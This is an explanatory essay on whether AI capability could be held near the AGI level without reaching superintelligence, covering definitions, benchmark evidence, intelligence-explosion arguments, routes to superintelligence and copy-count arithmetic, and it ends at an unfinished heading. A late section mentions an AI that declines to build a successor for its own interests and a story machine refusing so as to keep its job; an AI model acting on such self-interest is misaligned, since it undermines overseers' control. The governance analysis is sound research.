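# Could AGI be built without superintelligence following, and what governance would hold capability near the AGI level?

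## What do AGI and superintelligence mean, and what would it be to stop between them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks, such as reading, calculating, planning and writing software. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a general system far more capable than people in almost every domain. Neither term has an agreed technical definition. Even so, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the explicit goal of building AGI.

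A hold would be a deliberate limit that keeps AI capability near the AGI level, temporarily or permanently. It might be unnecessary if progress stalls near the human level by itself, or impossible if the ordinary ways of improving an AGI (more copies, faster chips, better methods, AI systems doing AI research) lead to superintelligence before anyone can legislate. Otherwise, a hold would have to be imposed through laws, treaties and company rules. How hard that would be depends partly on how far AGI is from superintelligence, and that distance varies widely between definitions.

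### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written by a group at Google DeepMind that includes the company's co-founder Shane Legg, gives the fullest recent definitions. It defines an AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with "Competent AGI" on an earlier scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, which rises from competent through expert and virtuoso to superhuman, where a system outperforms every individual person.

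The match is loose because Morris's scale compares a system with skilled adults, who can already do the task, whereas the median adult cannot write a program or read a chest X-ray. A literal median-human standard is therefore very low for specialist work. AI systems met it on much of this work some time ago, but they still fall short of AGI because they lack breadth.

The bar for superintelligence is far higher. An ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. It does so on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The comparison is limited to 2010 technology because people grow more capable as their tools improve, and a group with no limit on its tools could always match an ASI by building one first and giving it the problem. Systems that are superhuman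 in only one domain don't qualify, such as AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Both thresholds sit on one scale, which Genewein and colleagues borrow from Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in each, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can compute this score, and it appears in the definitions only to give informal terms some grounding. But on such a scale intelligence is a continuum, with no step at the human level where a developer would naturally stop.

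The thresholds for AGI and ASI are far apart. An ASI has to beat, in about one year, what 20,000 experts could produce in ten. A system at expert level in every field falls well short of that, as does one that beats every individual at everything but loses to a large laboratory. Genewein and colleagues have no name for either, though they concede that the first would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. A policy of stopping "before superintelligence" could therefore allow a machine with the combined skills of a first-rate chemist, lawyer and programmer, so it is very different from a policy of stopping at the median.

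### Two other ways to draw the line

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence by how they exceed people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. In Bostrom's example, a mind running ten thousand times faster than a brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

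Under Bostrom's classification, a developer could hold a model's quality fixed and still produce superintelligence through speed or numbers. A single scale would not show this. Bostrom also argued that any one of these forms could in time develop the technology for the other two. If so, blocking only one of them would at most delay it.

Aguirre defines AGI as a system that combines three properties: autonomy (it acts independently), generality (it works across a broad scope and adapts) and intelligence (it is competent at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at levels that match or exceed top human capability. This definition requires more competence than DeepMind's and explicitly requires autonomy, which DeepMind's short definition leaves implicit. A highly intelligent, general system that acted only under constant human direction would not be AGI in Aguirre's sense. Aguirre describes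 superintelligence as able to supplant companies or nations, not just individuals.

This way of drawing the line suggests that developers could stop by keeping any one of the properties low while pushing the others as far as they like. Aguirre advocates this approach and calls it "Tool AI". Its weak point is autonomy. To test a model on long tasks, evaluators routinely wrap it in a scaffold, ordinary software that gives the model tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. If a modest program around a finished model can supply much of the missing autonomy, turning a tool into an agent may take little extra work.

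### Why the AGI level is a band

No AI system so far has the ability profile of a median person. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by AI agents, that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, which settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But leading models still miscount objects in pictures. Researchers call such an uneven profile jagged. Genewein and colleagues conclude that because present systems are already superhuman in many respects and fall short only in generality, the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks.

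The best-known measure of the high end comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. It measures task difficulty, and the agent itself usually finishes much sooner. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

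Those figures are mostly for software tasks whose answers a program can check. The same update included work that calls for judgment, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Results also vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's older GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

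Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in real workplaces, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal figures partly support this. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents therefore had about an even chance of success on tasks of a few hours, while METR's estimate for the same chance is 27 hours. Part of the difference is that METR measures how long a task would take a newcomer with little context, who is slower than an experienced employee. But real research is also messier than a test, and some kinds are messier than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

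At the low end, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When models had to be right every time, across repeated runs and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

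Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a system that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time. The researchers also built the exam from questions that at least one model in a trial panel had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models miss easy questions in general. The pattern of the errors is more informative than their number. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text. Models also did poorly on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual skills. On 61.8% of its counting items, all eight of the models first tested failed in all three runs.

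Human abilities are uneven too, which makes "human level" a poor measure. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about scenes in which things move, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the pooled accuracy of human participants in every category of questions about real scenes, while people beat all the base models on a companion set about simulated scenes. The participants answered 84% of questions correctly when the motion made no difference to the answer, but 68.5% when it did, mostly because they failed to update the scene in their heads. People and models were tested on different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative.

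AGI is therefore a range of capability rather than a single point. The range begins when a system reaches the median on most tasks, and by then its best skills may be far beyond any expert's. If a regulator waited for the weakest skill to catch up, such as counting mugs, the system would already be far better than humans at mathematics and programming. But a rule that stopped development at the first superhuman skill would have taken effect when computers beat people at chess.

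### Compute, methods and self-improvement

The AI systems at issue are neural networks, very large sets of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the network does well at its tasks. The trained network is called a model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and developers pay for it once per model. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade.

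Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model after training. An owner with more of it can run more copies of the same model, run each copy faster, or let each one reason longer before it answers, without training a new model.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. In image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, has fallen about threefold a year. Recent estimates for modern AI models reach about sixfold a year.

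Effective compute combines these trends. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year, and they warn that each factor is uncertain. A hold that works by limiting chips would not stop the gains from algorithms. If a law froze physical training compute at today's level and research into methods went on as before, effective compute would still grow threefold a year, or 27-fold in three years.

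Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In full RSI, no human takes part. Some researchers expect full RSI to lead to a software intelligence explosion, an accelerating rise in capability from better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. The unqualified term also covers much milder things, and OpenAI uses it for any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI. RSI in that partial sense was under way by late 2026, but full RSI was not. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. It concluded, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.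 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

### What "stopping at AGI" can mean

In its strongest sense, stopping means a permanent ceiling on capability that no developer may pass. Aguirre proposes such a ceiling, but sets it below AGI. Governments would put hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI, and would keep developers from building AGI or superintelligence. The ceiling would have no expiry date, but Aguirre allows that humanity as a whole might one day choose to build more powerful systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. Until then, the burden of proof would fall on anyone who wants to lift the ceiling.

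Such a ceiling has to keep working through every improvement in hardware and methods. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. As the cost fell, more people would be able to break the limit.

A temporary halt ends on a date or when some condition is met. The best-known call for one came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A halt at AGI would work the same way at a higher level of capability. It would not have to last as long as a ceiling, and its value would depend on what people got done during it. Its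 particular danger is an overhang, a stock of unused chips and methods that builds up during the halt and allows a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If hardware, investment and algorithms all followed the trends above during a two-year halt on training, developers would end it with over a hundred times the effective compute they had at the start. If research on algorithms stopped too, the increase would be about 14-fold.

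In the loosest sense, stopping between AGI and superintelligence means pacing, in which capability keeps rising but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Pacing needs no fixed stopping level, but rival companies must accept a common measure of speed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, and the company has published its own internal figures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the step but notes that perplexity captures only the first phase of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable.

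### A million ordinary minds

All of these senses depend on being able to tell whether a system is an AGI or a superintelligence. Suppose a company builds a model that matches the median person at every cognitive task, then runs a million copies of it together on one project. Each copy is an AGI by DeepMind's definition, but it is unclear whether the million copies together are a superintelligence.

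Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, so a project made up of many copies could still count as one. The project supplies more than enough labour to qualify, since a million copies working at human speed put in 200,000 person-years in under three months. But this is the labour of median people, and a million adults who know no topology cannot together do a topologist's work.

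But they could produce one. One copy could study topology, and the company could then duplicate that copy, with its memories, as often as it liked. No human organisation can copy its best employee, and a collective that can copy its best member will not stay median for long. Genewein and colleagues consider a larger case, in which millions or billions of human-level instances each run orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to argue that this would not be the step from AGI to ASI. They leave open how much near-identical copies gain from working together, since human groups draw much of their strength from differences between members. Their definition therefore gives no firm answer for a collective that runs at human speed.

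Bostrom's definition gives a clearer answer. A collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, and some companies already employ more than a million people, so the copies fall short if they run at human speed. If they ran ten thousand times faster, each copy would be a speed superintelligence. By Aguirre's standard the copies are not even AGIs, because none of them matches top human capability. Yet Aguirre also describes superintelligent systems as forming aggregates far larger and more effective than any collection of people. A company might therefore reach superintelligence without ever building what Aguirre calls an AGI.

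Under each definition, whether the company's AI counts as superintelligence depends on how many copies run, how fast they run and how much they specialise. The company can change the first two with inference compute alone, and specialising the copies takes far less training than the original model did. A hold that capped only the training compute of new models would still let the company increase all three.

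## Why do many expect superintelligence to follow AGI?

Long before anyone could build human-level machines or superintelligence, philosophers and computer scientists argued that the first would lead to the second. Some of their arguments start with a machine that is already smarter than any human. Governance meant to hold capability near the AGI level would have to work earlier, on systems near the human level, so it matters what level of capability each argument starts from.

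### A machine that designs machines

The classic argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

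An ultraintelligent machine is already well past AGI, so the argument doesn't explain why an AGI would turn into one. Good filled this gap with a remark about cost. B. V. Bowden argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

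If Good's factor of two were right, the step from AGI to superintelligence would be short, because a developer's effective compute doubles in under four months at the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate. But Good gave no derivation for the factor. His claim that a machine of ordinary ability would not be profitable also looks wrong now. The owner of a human-level program can copy it and run it for less than a salary, so a company could make a great deal of money from AGI without going further.

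I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, probably with a very large artificial neural network. Today's leading systems do use large neural networks, but he was wrong about the date. His error is a reason to distrust forecasts of this kind, though his argument itself contains no dates.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's reasoning so that it starts at the human level. In the terms of Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, which is roughly an AGI. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

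1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing keeps people or machines from using their abilities.

The second premise bears most directly on whether capability could be held at the AGI level. Chalmers supports it with the idea of an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because parents cannot easily improve it to get more intelligent children. Brain emulation, which simulates a brain in software, is not extendible beyond a certain point, because a more accurate simulation is still the same mind. Machine learning probably is extendible. Its users can improve the learning algorithm or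 continue the training, and Chalmers expected this to take a human-level system past human level.

Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, a method that developers have extended many times. The premise that AGI will come from an extendible method is therefore better supported than it was in 2010. But a method can be extendible at one level and stop being so at a higher one, so success on the way to AGI cannot prove that the method will work beyond it. Machine learning has evidently kept working past the human level in mathematics, though nobody knows yet whether it will in subjects where models still trail people.

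The third premise extends Good's argument over many generations. If each system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the system after 49 generations is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. This assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If instead a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point. Both series start with the same 10% gain, so it would be impossible to tell from that gain alone which one had begun.

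Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but expects the returns to be good. He reasons that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance. That is weak support for a claim about dozens of generations of machines. A reader might still find each of the three premises likely, but the argument needs all of them. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.9, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only 0.73.

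### Is there anything special about the human level?

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that AI progress will probably continue past the human level without stopping, because nothing marks this level out in the space of possible minds. It is where one species ended up, with a brain that has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, limits that a data centre doesn't have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly argues in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that all humans together occupy one tiny dot in that space. If so, a system that improves steadily should spend little time between the level of an ordinary person and that of a genius.

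Bostrom describes the speed of the passage with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply near the human level, because success would attract money and researchers and the system would begin to do some of the design work itself. Progress would then slow only if recalcitrance rose faster than effort. If effort grew tenfold while improvements became five times harder, progress would still be twice as fast.

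The ratio is more useful for organising the question than for making predictions, since nobody can measure recalcitrance until the work is done. Limits on researchers, chips or the use of AI in research all reduce optimisation power, but by this ratio, halving that power would only halve the speed of progress. To hold capability steady, governments would have to bring it close to zero.

One objection is that human-built systems may stop improving at the limits of their makers' understanding, because people cannot design what they do not understand or grade work that is beyond them. The point about design has little force against machine learning, where practitioners design a training procedure and the skill emerges from it. MIRI replies with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and far surpassed human players in three days.

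The point about teachers is harder to dismiss. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a computer can check a formal proof, but there is no comparable test for a legal strategy or a theory of history. Genewein and colleagues list the lack of good tests for superhuman general ability as one thing that might slow progress. They also doubt that a modern model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to general relativity. Progress might therefore slow around the human level in subjects where people both supply the concepts and judge the results.

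### Intelligence as a single quantity

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, rejects the idea that intelligence is something developers can keep increasing. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Chollet argued that intelligence always belongs to a particular body, environment and set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days, and people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Chollet also argued that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools and other people, so a better brain alone would achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt does not speed up a whole factory.

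Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI's reply is that this average includes worlds with no patterns at all, and the real world has many. Take a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, an old rule of Laplace's puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

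After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. The rule starts with no information about the particular coin, yet it soon does well on any coin. A person is more general still. If the tosses repeat heads, tails, tails, the rule's probability for heads approaches 1/3, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each toss almost perfectly. So in any world that has patterns, some minds are more general than others, even if no mind is perfectly general.

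The argument from high IQs fails too. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the last century, did not have a brain a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's. Differences between people are therefore weak evidence of what a much larger difference would do. MIRI argues in its reply that nobody could have concluded from the abilities of the smartest chimpanzee that no human would walk on the Moon.

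Chollet's point about civilisation holds up better. A person raised alone in a forest would not build a rocket. But training gives an AI system much of what civilisation has written down. It may still lack laboratories, money and time for experiments. Yudkowsky accepts that these shortages slow progress, and guesses that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might advance the field only about fifty times faster. The figure is invented, but it illustrates how a bottleneck can cancel most of a speed-up and still leave very rapid change.

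Chalmers had already restated the argument without any general notion of intelligence. His version needs only two abilities. The first, G, is self-amplifying, which means that people can already build a system with more of G than they have, and that systems with more of G can build systems with proportionately more still. Programming is a plausible candidate. The second, H, is an ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that always rises when G increases enough. If both abilities exist, G grows explosively and H rises with it. Abilities with no such link to G could stay at their current level.

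This version fits the jagged systems of 2026 better than a single scale does. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also opposes treating intelligence as one linear quantity. It concludes that mistakes on obvious tasks do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a brilliant result on one kind of task does not show broad ability. Chollet's objection is therefore more a reason to expect uneven superintelligence than a reason to rule superintelligence out. A system might be far better than every research institute at programming and mathematics but have only ordinary judgment of people. Such a system would not meet DeepMind's definition of ASI, which covers virtually every task, but a government might still have good reason to stop it.

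### Would anyone go ahead?

Even if people could build superintelligence, they might not. Chalmers allows for this with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci mentioned the repeated phrase in a sceptical account of a talk on the argument, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The definition doesn't cover a lack of ability, so the argument would be wrong if superintelligence failed to appear because nobody had the ability to build it. If a defeater could be anything that stopped superintelligence, the argument would be nearly empty.

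Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as nuclear war or an energy shortage. Prinz (2013), a critic of the argument, thinks its most serious problem is that human life may end long before a singularity. Motivational defeaters concern what people or machines want. Developers may lose interest in going further, or others may stop them by legal, financial or military means. A hold is a motivational defeater, and Chalmers considers such defeaters the most likely reason for an intelligence explosion not to happen. The best-known philosophical argument for superintelligence is therefore compatible with a successful hold, although Chalmers doubts that active prevention could work indefinitely.

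The argument that someone will go ahead rests on the potential reward and on rivalry between states. Good cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". Good was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, since the machine might also make the human race redundant. Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent the creation of AI or AI+. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Genewein and colleagues describe the same pressure over a longer period, with states that adopt powerful technologies tending to survive and expand, and those that refuse them tending to lose influence.

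A conversation at a military academy is weak evidence of what a government would do. The reasoning also applies only to a country that stops alone. If an agreement reliably bound the foreign power too, stopping would no longer give that power the lead. Public opinion could also change. Genewein and colleagues think a large, visible accident could make further scaling politically impossible even if it remained technically feasible.

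Chalmers suggests that an AI+ might also decline to create a successor, either because its designers made it reluctant or because it saw that a successor would be against its interests. Good had come across this idea in a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

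### Many routes, one hold

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, larger models and more data; new algorithms; large collectives of AGIs; and recursive self-improvement. Running more copies at higher speed contributes to several of these and needs no new discovery. If any one route is enough, even a government determined to prevent superintelligence would have to block all four. Chalmers's argument, by contrast, fails if just one premise is false. A person can therefore doubt each specific account of how superintelligence will arrive and still think it likely to arrive.

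Suppose that a hold keeps each route closed for as long as it lasts with probability 0.9, and that the routes are independent. The chance that all four stay closed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

so there is about one chance in three that at least one opens. To reach 0.9 overall, the hold would have to keep each route closed with a probability of about 0.974. The length of the hold matters too. If 0.9 were the figure for a single year, the chance of getting through five years with every route closed would be about 0.12.

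But the routes are not independent. They use the same advanced chips, and much of the work on them is done in the same few laboratories. If one control governed all four, so that they could open only together, the chance of success would be 0.9 instead of 0.66. If no two routes could open in the same future, it would be 0.6, the lowest figure possible with these odds. A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Control over chips could restrict scaling, collectives and self-improvement together, since all three need a lot of computing power. It might restrict new algorithms less, because better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If one control closes the first three routes with probability 0.9, and an independent one closes off new algorithms with the same probability, the chance of success is 0.81.

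Shared controls are risky because a single hidden data centre could open three routes at once. The routes also affect one another. Genewein and colleagues expect developers to pursue new algorithms more intensely if scaling reaches a limit, and they note that progress on one route may boost the others. A law that closed the scaling route would therefore drive more research into new algorithms. Estimating the odds of closing each route separately, with the others still open, would overstate the chance of closing them all.

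Assuming that every open route leads to superintelligence is an error in the other direction. Collectives of AIs, for instance, may fall short of it. In its reply, MIRI points out that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online with the help of four chess masters. Copies of an AI could share information much faster than those players did, but numbers alone do not guarantee brilliance. If each open route had only a one in three chance of leading to superintelligence, the chance of avoiding superintelligence would rise from 0.66 to 0.87, even if the routes were independent.

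The arithmetic helps compare designs for holding capability near the AGI level, even though none of these probabilities has been measured. Four routes under one reliable control may be safer than two routes that need separate controls.

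## Which improvements to an AGI would need no new discovery?

A company with a working AGI and enough chips could run it faster, copy it, let it think for longer, give it tools and organise the copies into teams. Several routes to superintelligence begin with these steps, all of which companies already take routinely with systems that fall short of AGI.

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) sorts the advantages that a digital mind would have over a human one. Its hardware could let it follow a single line of thought faster and pursue more of them at once. It could also cooperate better, because copies can share skills and communicate more easily than people do. These advantages mostly require chips, while the other main group, self-improvement, includes better algorithms and new mental modules, which somebody would have to invent.

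Genewein and colleagues give a similar list: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and direct sharing of experience. All of these grow with computing power. People benefit from faster computers too, but much less, because their brains stay the same.

### Speed, copies and memory

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, and it writes them one at a time. Faster chips, or more chips for each copy, shorten the wait between tokens. Anthropic already sells speed this way. The "fast mode" of its Claude Fable 5.2 model writes up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*.

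Speed lets a system finish sooner, but it doesn't help with a problem the system could never solve. It also does little for work that depends on slow physical processes, such as growing cells or building a chip factory.

Copying an AGI adds labour. A trained model is a file, and a copy can include everything the original has stored in memory. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades, but the owner of an artificial researcher could run 20 times as many copies within hours by moving chips from other work.

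Copying doesn't make any one copy more intelligent, but it can raise the chance that one of them succeeds. If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 copies solves it is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

The owner also needs a way to recognise the right answer. And copies of the same model are far from independent. In one experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave their working version of a program the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and they ran into similar failures. If every copy misses a solution for the same reason, more attempts won't find it.

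Engineers can give a model more memory partly by buying hardware. They can also connect it to a database that it searches as it works, which gives it almost unlimited recall. Learning a new skill on the job and keeping it is harder, and Genewein and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of present systems. They expect developers to need some advances of this kind to reach AGI, so the owner of an AGI would probably already have them.

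Copies can also pool what they learn, most simply by writing notes for one another. If the copies are identical, their owner can also compute how each copy's experience would change the network's weights, average those changes, and apply the result to every copy. A thousand copies that each spend a day on a different job could then produce one model that has learned from a thousand days of work. How much it would learn is uncertain, because records of another agent's actions don't always contain what a learner needs to make good decisions itself.

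### Longer thinking and better tools

A model can spend more computation on a problem by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Unlike extra speed, this can solve problems the model would otherwise get wrong. Genewein and colleagues regard it as a major advantage over people, even if the returns diminish.

The returns from searching with more computing power probably do diminish. If a problem offers ten options at every step and a system searches all of them, a thousand times as much computing power lets it look three steps further ahead, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. A system with good enough judgment to discard all but three options at each step could look about six steps further with the same increase. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs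 come from searching more efficiently. Improving a model's judgment usually means training it further.

Extra thinking also helps less with errors that don't come from reasoning. On Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions, it helped much less with pictures than with text. Nobody knows where the returns would level off for an AGI, or whether they would level off at the same point in law as in mathematics.

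Tools can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. A model that calculates unreliably can write a program to do the sum, and a model that cannot picture how a bridge will sway can run a simulation. The results are as good as the tool allows, which may be far better than any person could manage. But the model still has to choose what to calculate and notice when the answer makes no sense.

### How many copies could one company run?

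The chips that train a model can run it afterwards. Suppose that a company trains an AGI with 10^26 operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its chips perform

10^26 / (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second

If the finished model needs 2 × 10^12 operations per token, the same chips can produce about 5.8 million tokens a second, enough to run about 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

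This result depends on several assumptions:

- **Training run.** The 10^26 operations and the 100 days are round figures for illustration. If the company had done the same training in 50 days, it would own twice as many chips and could run twice as many copies.
- **Model size.** A network performs roughly two operations per token for each number it uses, so this model uses a trillion numbers at a time. One that used ten trillion could run only a tenth as many copies.
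- **Efficiency.** The chips do as much useful work per second when they run the model as when they train it. This is generous, because chips that generate text often sit waiting for data to arrive from memory.
- **Reading.** The calculation counts only the tokens that the copies write. Reading also takes operations, and agents often read much more than they write.
- **Pace.** Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, roughly three times the speed of ordinary speech.

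Real agents may use tokens faster than this. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search for the proof about fluid flow, in which around 10,000 agents worked at once. The search lasted 88 hours and produced about 130 billion output tokens. If all the agents ran throughout, they averaged about 41 tokens a second each. At that pace, the company in the example could run about 140,000 copies.

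Even the lower figure of 140,000 copies would provide as many working hours as about 600,000 full-time employees, because the copies don't sleep. The company could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. If Anthropic's fast mode costs twice as much because it uses twice as much chip time per token, the 580,000 copies could become about 116,000 that each run 2.5 times as fast.

If the company's effective compute then rose tenfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, it could run 5.8 million copies of the same model after one year and 580 million after three. But part of this growth comes from better chips and algorithms, which are new discoveries. The table separates the factors.

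| What continues to improve | Yearly growth | Copies after one year | Copies after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 580,000 | 580,000 |
| Spending on chips only | 2.5-fold | 1.5 million | 9 million |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 1.7 million | 16 million |
| Spending, chips and algorithms | about 10-fold | 5.8 million | 580 million |

If investors kept raising their spending at the recent rate, that spending alone would therefore multiply the workforce of AGI copies about 16 times in three years. Companies now use much of their new computing power for larger models, which cost more to run. If a hold froze the model at the AGI level, they could no longer use the computing power that way and might well run more copies instead.

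### What large teams of agents have done

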